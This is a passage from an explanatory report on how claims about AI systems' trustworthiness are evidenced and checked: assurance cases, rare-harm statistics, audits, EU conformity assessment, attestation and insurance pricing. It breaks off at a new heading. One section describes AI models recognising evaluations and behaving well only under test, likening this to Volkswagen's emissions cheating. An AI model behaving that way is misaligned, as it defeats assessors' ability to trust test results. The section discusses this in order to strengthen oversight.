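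Of these methods, feedback on outcomes and wording that matches a model's confidence have the better evidence for helping users tell when to rely on a system. Both give users information that differs between good and bad advice, or between good and bad systems. Accurate confidence scores can do the same, but better decisions also require the user to do well where the model does badly. Deciding before seeing the system's advice helps people use what they already know, so it should help experts more than beginners. Explanations need to be easy to check, and warnings need to describe cases users can recognise.

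### Comparing trust and trustworthiness during use

Most of these aids treat every user alike, although one may need a warning and another encouragement. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test chatbot that estimates how much its user trusts it and responds if the estimate is too high or too low. At each step t, it calculates a gap:

Δₜ = Hₜ − Mₜ

Hₜ is the estimate of the user's trust and Mₜ is the estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The user counts as overtrusting if Hₜ − Mₜ is above a threshold τ, and as undertrusting if it is below −τ. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

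Hₜ depends mostly on whether the user accepted the latest response, and partly on her ratings. Mₜ combines evidence for and against the system's trustworthiness with an undecided share, which is split equally between the two. At the start, the shares were 0.85 for, 0 against and 0.15 undecided, so Mₜ was 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925. This was the model's score on a general test of knowledge. A hidden researcher then recorded good and bad events, which raised or lowered Mₜ.

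One participant without legal training began with an estimated trust of 0.658, while the system's estimated trustworthiness was 0.925. The gap was −0.267, so the chatbot classed her as undertrusting. A few steps later, her estimated trust had risen to 0.876, while planted flaws had lowered the system's estimated trustworthiness to 0.492. The gap was now 0.384, far above 0.06. For overtrust, the design calls for a warning to check the output and an instruction to the language model to explain its limits. Part of this gap arose because the researcher recorded the latest flaw before the participant had seen it. Once she had seen it, her estimated trust fell to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158.

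Errors in either estimate carry straight through to the gap:

estimated gap = true gap + error in Hₜ − error in Mₜ

If the chatbot overestimates a user's trust by 0.04 and underestimates its own trustworthiness by 0.04, a perfectly calibrated user appears to overtrust it by 0.08, which is enough to trigger a warning in a legal task. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the errors cancel out.

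Larger errors can make the chatbot give users the opposite of the help they need. All 15 participants started out classed as undertrusting because of a general knowledge score, which is weak evidence of how trustworthy the system is on legal work. Suppose the system's real trustworthiness on the legal task was 0.55. The participant's initial trust of 0.658 would then have been 0.108 too high, but the chatbot's message for undertrust is that users can rely on the system. Hₜ can be just as misleading, since someone in a hurry may accept every response without trusting any of them.

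The study covered only 144 steps, and the researchers did not assign the responses at random, so it cannot establish what works. The gap exceeded the threshold at 103 steps. When users were overtrusting, a warning alone left their estimated trust unchanged 21 times out of 26. Extra explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases of overtrust, and they raised the user's trust further in three of the four. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases because it raised the system's estimated trustworthiness, whether or not the user's trust fell. But someone has to know that an answer is wrong to correct it, and Ding and colleagues knew where the flaws were because they had planted them.

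## Turning claims about a system into evidence others can check

Ding and colleagues built a chatbot whose figure for its own trustworthiness came from a test of general knowledge, although its users were doing legal work. Anyone who wants to rely on such a figure has to find out what the test was, who ran it, and whether the system they are using is still the one that was tested.

### Trust in the evaluation

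Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can have good reason to trust a model. *Intrinsic* trust comes from following the model's reasoning and finding it sound, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Few users can follow a large model's reasoning, so most of their warranted trust has to be extrinsic, which Jacovi and colleagues conclude is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A nurse who believes that the sepsis tool catches 85 cases in 100 is trusting that its evaluators counted the right patients in the right way.

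They describe three sources for such a count. An expert can examine the system and report an opinion, but then the nurse has to decide whether the expert deserves trust. Records from real use are the most realistic source, but nobody can choose which cases turn up, and a hospital might go months without seeing sepsis in a pregnant patient. A test set, a collection of cases with known answers, is less realistic, but the tester can design it around one contract, for example by including enough patients of each ethnic group to compare them.

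Test sets and records of use are good evidence only under three conditions:

- The data represent the cases that the claim is about, and the recorded answers are correct.
- The process that produces the cases changes very little between the test and later use.
- The metric captures the contract, so that a system passes if it can keep the contract and fails if it can't.

The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied between hospitals, and its alerts surged when the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. Under Epic's metric, the model also got credit for cases that doctors had already found.

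The third condition is often the hardest to meet, because people state contracts in words that have to be translated into numerical metrics. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once. Suppose 4 per cent of one group of patients develop sepsis and 2 per cent of another. A perfect tool would make no errors in either group, so it would pass a test of equal error rates. But it would fail a test of equal flagging rates, because it would flag twice as large a share of the first group. Others can check a claim that the tool is "fair" only if it specifies the measure.

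Even a sound evaluation is of limited use to outsiders if only the developer can see it. By 2020, AI companies had published many statements of ethical principles, but outsiders had no way to tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, recommends that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be shown false and backed by evidence and arguments that others can assess. It proposes ten mechanisms for supporting such claims, including third-party audits, incident sharing, and secure hardware.

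### A small assurance case

One piece of evidence rarely supports a whole claim, so engineers combine several in an assurance case. A safety case is an assurance case for a claim about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context.

The hospital's safety officer could write a short one for the sepsis tool. Her top claim is that on this hospital's surgical wards, version 4.1 of the tool, at its current alert threshold, flags at least 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, early enough to treat them. She deliberately leaves out the maternity ward. The claim rests on four sub-claims. All the numbers here are invented.

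| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The tool detects enough cases** | It flagged 340 of the 400 sepsis cases in two years of surgical records, before treatment began | Next year's patients will be similar | Some cases may never have reached the records |
| **Alerts reach a nurse** | All 500 test alerts reached a nurse's phone within a minute | Network faults are no more common at night | Every test took place on a weekday |
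| **The hospital runs the version it tested** | An engineer recorded the version and threshold | Nobody changes the threshold without a record | The maker can install updates remotely |
| **Staff will notice if the tool gets worse** | Doctors review every sepsis case each month, with or without an alert | The review finds the cases that the tool missed | About 17 cases a month is a small sample |

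The size of the test matters as much as the percentage. With 340 of 400 cases flagged, the officer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least about 82 in 100, which is enough for her claim. If the maker's brochure reported the same percentage from 85 of 100 cases, that calculation would support only a rate of at least about 78 in 100, which is too low to show that the system meets the contract.

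A sceptic would probably start with the patients missing from the records. If another 30 surgical patients had sepsis that neither the staff nor the tool detected, the tool would have flagged 340 of 430, or 79 per cent, and the top claim would be false. More records of the same kind would have the same gap, so the hospital would need doctors to re-examine a random sample of patients whom nobody had flagged.

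The wording of the top claim is also open to challenge, because it doesn't mention false alarms. A tool that raised an alert for every patient would flag 100 of 100 cases and satisfy the claim. The claim also doesn't cover whether the alerts help patients. The officer can fix the first omission by adding a limit on alerts per real case. Fixing the second would take a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the tool.

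The fourth sub-claim is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the doctors raise an alarm if the tool caught 13 or fewer of the last 20 cases. They would notice a fall in its catch rate to 60 per cent three times in four, but a fall to 78 per cent, which already breaks the contract, only about one time in eight.

Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the officer is 95 per cent sure of each of the four sub-claims, and the top claim depends on all of them, she may be only 80 per cent sure of the top claim.

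According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an explicit safety argument has the benefit of being open to attack, which helps to stress-test a risk assessment and can help outsiders spot its shortcomings. This works only if somebody looks for them. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades. The list of known doubts is therefore a good place to start reading an assurance case, and an empty list is a reason for suspicion.

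### Rare harms and the rule of three

All 500 test alerts arrived, but this does not show that alerts never fail to arrive. Suppose each alert fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N alerts all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ N = 2.996 ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

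Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 alerts, the bound is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

The rule requires a great deal of testing when the harm is rare. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, down from about 1.2 in 2024. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles (2.996 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million) without a single death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 1.1. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when the rate was almost the same. They found that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

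Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, so with no deaths it would have just about reached the required distance. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ploughed into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car was killed. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a second driver then hit him. Each fatal crash raises the bound and the distance needed:

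| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles (per 100 million) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.1 | 272 million |
| **1** | 1.7 | 431 million |
| **2** | 2.3 | 572 million |
| **3** | 2.9 | 705 million |

With two fatal crashes, the best single estimate is 2 ÷ 2.713, or 0.74 per 100 million miles. This is below the national figure, but the upper bound is about twice that figure. The data on deaths alone are therefore consistent with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers or one that is somewhat more dangerous.

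Excluding both crashes because human drivers caused them would be fair only if the human benchmark also excluded crashes caused by other drivers. The comparison also puts the fleet at a disadvantage in how it counts crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death across the miles of both cars, whereas the table counts a crash against the fleet whenever one of its cars is involved. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo had done little of its driving.

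Even a good system could easily fail a test that requires 272 million miles without a death. For a fleet five times as safe as the national average, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.6. Its chance of having none is therefore 55 per cent (e^−0.6), so it would fail almost half the time.

Safety researchers get around this by counting more common events, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo's strongest results use these counts. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones. That seems likely for most crashes, but it would fail if the cars had a rare blind spot that was nearly always deadly, so an assurance case should list this assumption.

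The rule of three also requires that the trials resemble random draws from real use, which seriously limits its value for chatbots that someone might try to misuse. Three million harmless answers to typical users would put the rate of dangerous answers below one in a million, but a person trying to get instructions for a weapon asks unusual questions and keeps rephrasing them until one works.

### Independent audits and tests

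If a company tests its own product, a buyer can't tell whether it ran ten tests and published the best one. An independent test, such as the Michigan team's study of Epic's model, removes that doubt. An audit is broader and may also cover records, staff and procedures. Both are limited by the assessor's access and time, so they can't rule out problems in whatever the company didn't show.

The main difficulty in checking claims about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is access, since much of the evidence is secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep but secure access to non-public information. It defines four assurance levels, from time-limited reviews of particular systems to continuous verification with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The levels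 describe how thoroughly a claim was checked, so a company could pass a demanding audit of a modest claim.

Aidan Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), discuss reviews of whether a company follows its own published safety policy, or framework. Such a review can find where a company has broken its policy, but a company could comply fully with a weak one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that a safety framework covers a whole organisation, while a safety case assesses the risks of one system. A company can use a safety case to explain how it has followed its framework, including the parts that require judgment.

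OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

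Some of the company's claims are easy to check. It says that its frontier training has no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outside assessor could give halt orders at random times and time the response. By the rule of three, 60 successes in a row would put the failure rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1 per cent. The claim that a model is well aligned is much harder to check, because it covers behaviour in situations that nobody has thought of yet.

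OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same month, names four outside research organisations that are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment, under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should produce much better evidence than testing through the public product, but readers outside the company still depend on what the assessors are allowed to publish and when.

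### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must show before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called *conformity assessment*. For some products, a *notified body*, an organisation approved by a national authority, carries out the assessment. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or marking exams, the maker does the assessment itself.

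The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2028. A grace period can exempt systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design.

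One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A maker that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially adopted for the purpose, is presumed to conform to the matching requirements. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their makers to a code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

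The sepsis tool would fall under the later date. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate reform, to apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The omnibus left devices that need a notified body's approval in the high-risk regime, according to another firm, Taylor Wessing. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects one integrated assessment under the Act and medical device law. It also warns that its members may need a new official designation for AI work, which could leave too few of them available.

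The strength of such an assessment depends on what the assessor is allowed to examine. BSI (2026), a British standards organisation whose group includes a notified body, asked legislators to restore wording that would allow notified bodies to assess the data used for training, validation and testing. An assessor who cannot see the test data has to rely on the maker's claim that it was representative.

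A certificate shows that someone found the maker's required documents and procedures adequate on a given date. Breast implants from the French company PIP had such a certificate, and the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had reviewed the company's quality system and design file. PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from inspectors until French authorities inspected the factory in 2010. A quality system helps honest makers avoid mistakes, but to catch a dishonest maker, an assessor has to visit unannounced and examine what is inside the product.

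### Incident reports

Mandatory incident reports provide evidence about a system after sale. EU medical device law requires makers to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, and US operators of driverless cars have to report crashes. Reports are particularly good at revealing kinds of failure that no one had tested for. They also give a minimum count of incidents.

Incident reports cannot show how often a system causes harm unless someone also knows how much people used it, and they omit harms that nobody connects with the system. Suppose one hospital reports three cases of sepsis that its tool missed, and another reports none. The second hospital may have a better tool, or it may not review patients who got no alert. Punishing the first hospital for its three reports would give hospitals a reason to stop looking for missed cases.

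### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Suppose a simple sepsis tool calculates a score that includes 2 points for each unit of lactate, a substance that rises in the blood during sepsis. Because 2 is positive, raising a patient's lactate while everything else stays the same can never lower the score. This is true for every possible patient, which testing could not establish.

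Proving things about neural networks is much harder. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the networks in a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, the simple units that do the calculation, and the models behind chatbots are vastly larger. Proofs about the ordinary software around a model are often more practical. A hospital could ask for a proof that the program sends an alert whenever the score passes the threshold.

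No proof could establish that the tool catches 80 of every 100 sepsis cases, because no formula defines sepsis or determines who will fall ill next year. A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, such as that the tool's score never falls when lactate rises, and a score with that property may still be useless at detecting sepsis. Any proof applies to a mathematical description of the program, so it doesn't show that the chip follows that description or that the hospital is running that program.

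### Attestation

The last of these doubts has a technical remedy. *Attestation* is a way for a computer to demonstrate to someone at a distance which program it is running. Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone alone. The process has four steps:

1. Apple publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each software release in a public log. It can add entries to this log but cannot remove or alter one without leaving a trace.
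2. When a server starts, its hardware takes the fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key stored in the chip.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.
4. Apple also publishes the software itself, and outside researchers can inspect it for flaws.

A user doesn't have to believe Apple's promise not to store her data, because researchers can check whether the published program stores it, and her phone sends data only to that program. This is about as close as a commercial service has come to what Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020.

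Attestation shows only that the program is the published one. A program that has a security hole or gives bad medical advice will still pass. The user also has to trust the chip and the company that made it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected systems on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys used for attestation. The attack did not involve Apple's chips, but it shows how much the security of such systems depends on who has physical access to the servers.

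For the sepsis tool, attestation would replace the engineer's note as evidence for the third sub-claim. The hospital could set its computers to reject any version or threshold other than those tested. The other evidence would then be more useful, because the 340 cases would at least concern the program now running.

### Evidence about a system that keeps changing

Makers eventually update their systems, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Jang (2026) raises this problem for insurers in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The population of human drivers changes gradually, so last year's claims are a decent guide to next year's, but a new software release can change the risk of every car in a fleet overnight. If every release meant starting the record again, the rule of three would be unworkable. Waymo drove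 about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would need some 16 months on unchanged software to build a new record of 272 million miles without a death.

Insurers have a partial answer, which is to let old evidence count for less instead of discarding it. In the classical method, an estimate for one city or one type of driver is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × wider average

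Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the amount of experience, such as miles driven, and K is larger when records are noisy and smaller when the groups really differ. If a city has 4 crashes per million miles, the whole fleet has 6, and Z is 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 crashes per million miles. Jang extends this to software versions, so the estimate for a new release starts close to the fleet's average and moves toward the release's own crash rate as it accumulates miles.

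When tested on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, the method gave the four cities' own data weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even a city with millions of miles of driving should get most of its estimate from data outside that city. Jang's version also gives more weight to data from cities with similar streets, but it would take about twelve cities to show that this improves on simpler methods.

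This approach assumes that a new release resembles earlier ones, which would be false if the release had an entirely new fault. The best protection is to repeat any tests that take little effort. The hospital can run version 4.2 on its 400 stored cases in an afternoon and see whether it still flags 340. It can't tell from those cases whether its patients have changed, so the monthly review has to continue. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, although the effect of this rule depends on which updates count as substantial.

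### Auditors paid by the companies they check

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those chosen by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

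The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements mattered most. It still suggests that the problem lies more in who hires the auditor than in auditing itself. Measuring pollution is also simpler than judging an AI model, and repeat checks work best where two competent people should get the same number.

OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which may discourage an assessor from going easy on a future employer. But OpenAI chose the assessors itself. An outsider could reasonably give their findings more weight if a regulator or insurer had chosen them, and more still if a second team had repeated some of the work.

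### Systems that recognise a test

Finally, a system might behave well only when someone is checking. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Engineers deliberately programmed the cars to do this, but an AI model could learn something similar in training.

Models can tell tests from real use to some degree. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish evaluations from real conversations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans, and models have become much more capable since. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more in some cases when researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent being tested.

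The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share d of all tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining N × (1 − d) tests are informative, so the rule of three becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (N × (1 − d))

Three thousand tests without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. If the model recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, the bound rises to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Nobody knows exactly what share of tests a model recognises, and a model that conceals when it recognises a test would make that share look smaller than it is.

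Assessors can reduce d by building tests out of real conversations, or they can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, which is Goodfire's speciality. Monitoring real use avoids the problem, since there is no test to recognise, but it finds failures only after they have happened. All these methods help, but none can rule out the possibility that a model is better at spotting tests than the assessors are at disguising them.

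For this reason, a safety case for a very capable model should not rest on good behaviour alone. It can also use safeguards that don't need the model's cooperation. For example, an assessor can check that a training cluster has no internet connection by inspecting the cables, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested. A halt order that takes effect within 35 seconds doesn't need the model's cooperation either, but someone first has to notice a reason to give it.

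## How evidence reaches stakeholders, and whether it changes trust

An assessor who has timed a halt order, or a safety officer who has counted 340 detected sepsis cases out of 400, has first-hand evidence about a system. Most people affected by the system have only such experts' reports, which usually reach them through several other people.

### How one judgment becomes a cue for the next

The social level of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how people who have formed an opinion of a system produce new cues, such as a test report, a certificate or a remark to a colleague, which others use to form their own opinions. Schlicker and colleagues call a cue *primary* if it comes straight from the system and *secondary* if it comes from someone's assessment of it. If a nurse discovers that a system missed a case of sepsis, the miss is a primary cue for her, and her complaint about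 it is a secondary cue for the next shift.

Secondary cues save a lot of work, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. A developer may be satisfied if a system beats its rivals on a standard test, and managers may be satisfied if it cuts costs. A nurse who hears that both are happy with the sepsis tool may wrongly assume that they judged it by her standards. Cues can also pass from users back to developers. If the nurse's complaint reaches the developer as a bug report, the developer may think less of the tool and repair it.

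Suppose the maker of the sepsis tool tests it on surgical patients, and the result then passes from one party to the next. The wording here is invented.

| From and to | The message | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer to auditor** | "Version 4.1 flagged 340 of 400 surgical patients with sepsis before treatment. About one alert in seven was real. We did not test maternity patients." | Nothing yet |
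| **Auditor to regulator** | "Version 4.1 detects 85 per cent of sepsis cases in surgical patients." | The false alarms and the size of the test |
| **Regulator to hospital** | "Approved for detecting sepsis. For conditions, see annex C." | The limit to surgical patients, unless someone opens the annex |
| **Hospital to nurse** | "Our new sepsis tool is approved and 85 per cent accurate." | The version, and what the 85 per cent measures |
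| **Nurse to patient** | "The computer is watching you, and it says you're fine." | Any chance of a miss |

Nobody in this chain intends to deceive anyone, but a nurse who reads "85 per cent accurate" could easily think that 85 of every 100 alerts are real. In the earlier example of 1,000 surgical patients, the tool raised 17 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about 15 of every 100 alerts were real. Patients on the maternity ward get the same reassurance as everyone else, although the tool misses 40 of every 100 cases there.

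Schlicker and colleagues note that people may pass on false information deliberately, misjudge the system, or leave things out to be brief or to protect confidential data. Brevity causes most of the harm in this chain, and it is hard to prevent because a secondary cue is meant to be shorter than the evidence. The best protection is to keep any condition that would change the next person's decision. Adding the three words "in surgical patients" to the approval might stop the maternity ward from switching the tool on.

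NIST's draft equation for user trust does not account for such a chain, since it covers one user, one system and one context. In its *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) to NIST, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that the user in the draft's own medical example is a doctor, but the patient has the most at stake. Some patients trust their doctors less than others do, whether or not the doctor trusts the AI. The institute suggested that "user trust potential" should take both people into account.

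The criticism is right, but this remedy would combine two people's opinions into one number. If the doctor trusts the system but the patient doesn't trust the doctor, the doctor may use the system and the patient may refuse the treatment. A combined score would predict neither the use nor the refusal. Schlicker and colleagues take the better approach of treating the opinions as two linked judgments. The institute also wanted NIST to add "loyalty", meaning whose goals a system serves. A diagnostic system could serve the hospital by keeping costs down, or the doctor by reducing her legal liability, and the hospital and the doctor could both sincerely recommend it to a patient even though it put the patient's interests last.

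### Evidence for different decisions

The parties in the chain have different decisions to make, so they need different evidence.

| | Decision | Evidence that can help |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor** | Is the maker's claim true? | Test data, logs and access to the system |
| **Regulator** | May the maker sell it, and for what use? | An assurance case, independent tests, incident reports |
| **Hospital** | Should we buy it, and for which wards? | Results on the hospital's own records, false alarms per real case |
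| **Insurer** | Should we cover it, and at what price? | Claims or accidents, together with the amount of use |
| **Nurse** | Should I act on this alert, or relax when there is none? | The reason for the alert, and the kinds of patient the tool tends to miss |
| **Patient** | Should I accept this care or ask for another check? | Who checks the tool, what happens if it fails, and whom to ask |

A hospital can use a catch rate of 85 per cent, but a nurse can't tell from it whether the system has missed the patient in front of her. A mathematical proof that satisfies an auditor may mean nothing to a patient. The hospital needs the detail, so simplifying the evidence for everyone doesn't solve the problem. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off between simplicity and complexity in interviews about AI labels. Some interviewees worried that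 technical measures would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. One way to serve both groups is to publish a short statement for the ward that links to the full report.

### Insurers and the price of uncertainty

An insurer has to turn its confidence in a system into a price. In the credibility formula introduced earlier, a city's own record gets the weight Z = w ÷ (w + K), and the wider average gets the rest. Here w is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is the number of miles at which the city's own record counts as much as the average. Jang applied the formula to Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. The average across the four cities was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

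| | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| **San Francisco** | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| **Los Angeles** | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| **Austin** | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

For Phoenix, the calculation is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37. The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles.

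Waymo's cars in Austin crashed at almost twice the average rate, but this barely changes the estimate for Austin, which seems too cautious. At the average rate, Austin would have had about 41 crashes, and chance alone would very rarely produce the 74 it had. But Austin's rate may be overstated, because Jang had to estimate each city's miles from its share of all Waymo's driving to date, and a newer service like Austin's probably accounts for more of the recent miles than of the total.

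For any city where the fleet has never driven, w and Z are both 0, so the basic formula predicts the average of 5.59. Jang's extended method gives more weight to data from cities with similar roads, pedestrian traffic and past crashes. On its similarity scale from 0 to 1, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin. The method predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles in Boston, 0.98 in Denver and 0.68 in Miami.

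Those predictions are suspiciously low, since even Phoenix had 2.90. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In Jang's model, the version involved in nearly all the crashes multiplies the crash rate by about six. Including this effect would give roughly 7 in Boston, 6 in Denver and 4 in Miami. An insurer who used the published figures could undercharge by a factor of six.

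The method's treatment of uncertainty is more useful. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami, so the Miami estimate is much less certain and new evidence changes it more, as it should. Three crashes in the first million miles would raise Miami's estimate from 0.68 to 2.13, but Denver's only from 0.98 to 1.76. It is less clear that similarity should affect the price yet. When Jang hid each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, using the similarity scores worked no better than treating the cities as interchangeable.

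Insurers' costs depend on claims, and most reported crashes don't lead to one. The claims study by Waymo and Swiss Re counted 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million. If the average claim cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the expected cost would be about $22,000 per million miles, and the insurer would add a margin because costs might be higher in a new city. That margin is one of the few numerical measures of stakeholder confidence, and the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. The measure is rough because competition also affects prices and some harms never lead to a claim.

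### A robo-advisor with a mathematical proof

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two kinds of assurance would affect how people invest. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros and investing some of it through an online bank. It randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers: a program called FinBot with no information about its quality, FinBot with a certificate from the testing organisation TÜV, FinBot with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human. Participants then rated their trust in the adviser and decided how much money to invest through it.

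| | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FinBot, no assurance** | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| **FinBot, certified** | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| **FinBot, proven** | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| **Human adviser** | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three versions of FinBot did not differ significantly in trust or investment (p = 0.52 and p = 0.54). A second test, based on ranks, also found no significant difference, although the medians look suggestive and the paper's subtitle raises the possibility that proof is "decisive for investment behavior". The amounts invested varied so widely that the proof could plausibly have changed the mean by anything from a decrease of about 3,000 euros to an increase of about 12,000 euros. The study therefore rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

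The proof did make people feel they better understood how FinBot worked (3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 with no assurance). This is slightly worrying, because the study materials barely explained what formal verification is.

News of the investment's performance had a much greater effect. Half of the participants read that the investment had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3 per cent a year. The first group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and the second rated it at 3.42.

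The participants had sensible reasons for their reactions, so the results don't show that people ignore good evidence and respond to luck. The proof covered whether FinBot respected a client's preferences, for example by recommending low-risk investments to a cautious person. It did not show that FinBot picked profitable investments, so someone who mainly wanted a good return had little reason to invest more. The participants who lost money read that both the investment strategy and the market had failed, so it was reasonable for them to trust the adviser less. Tausch and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had real money at stake.

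### Certification labels

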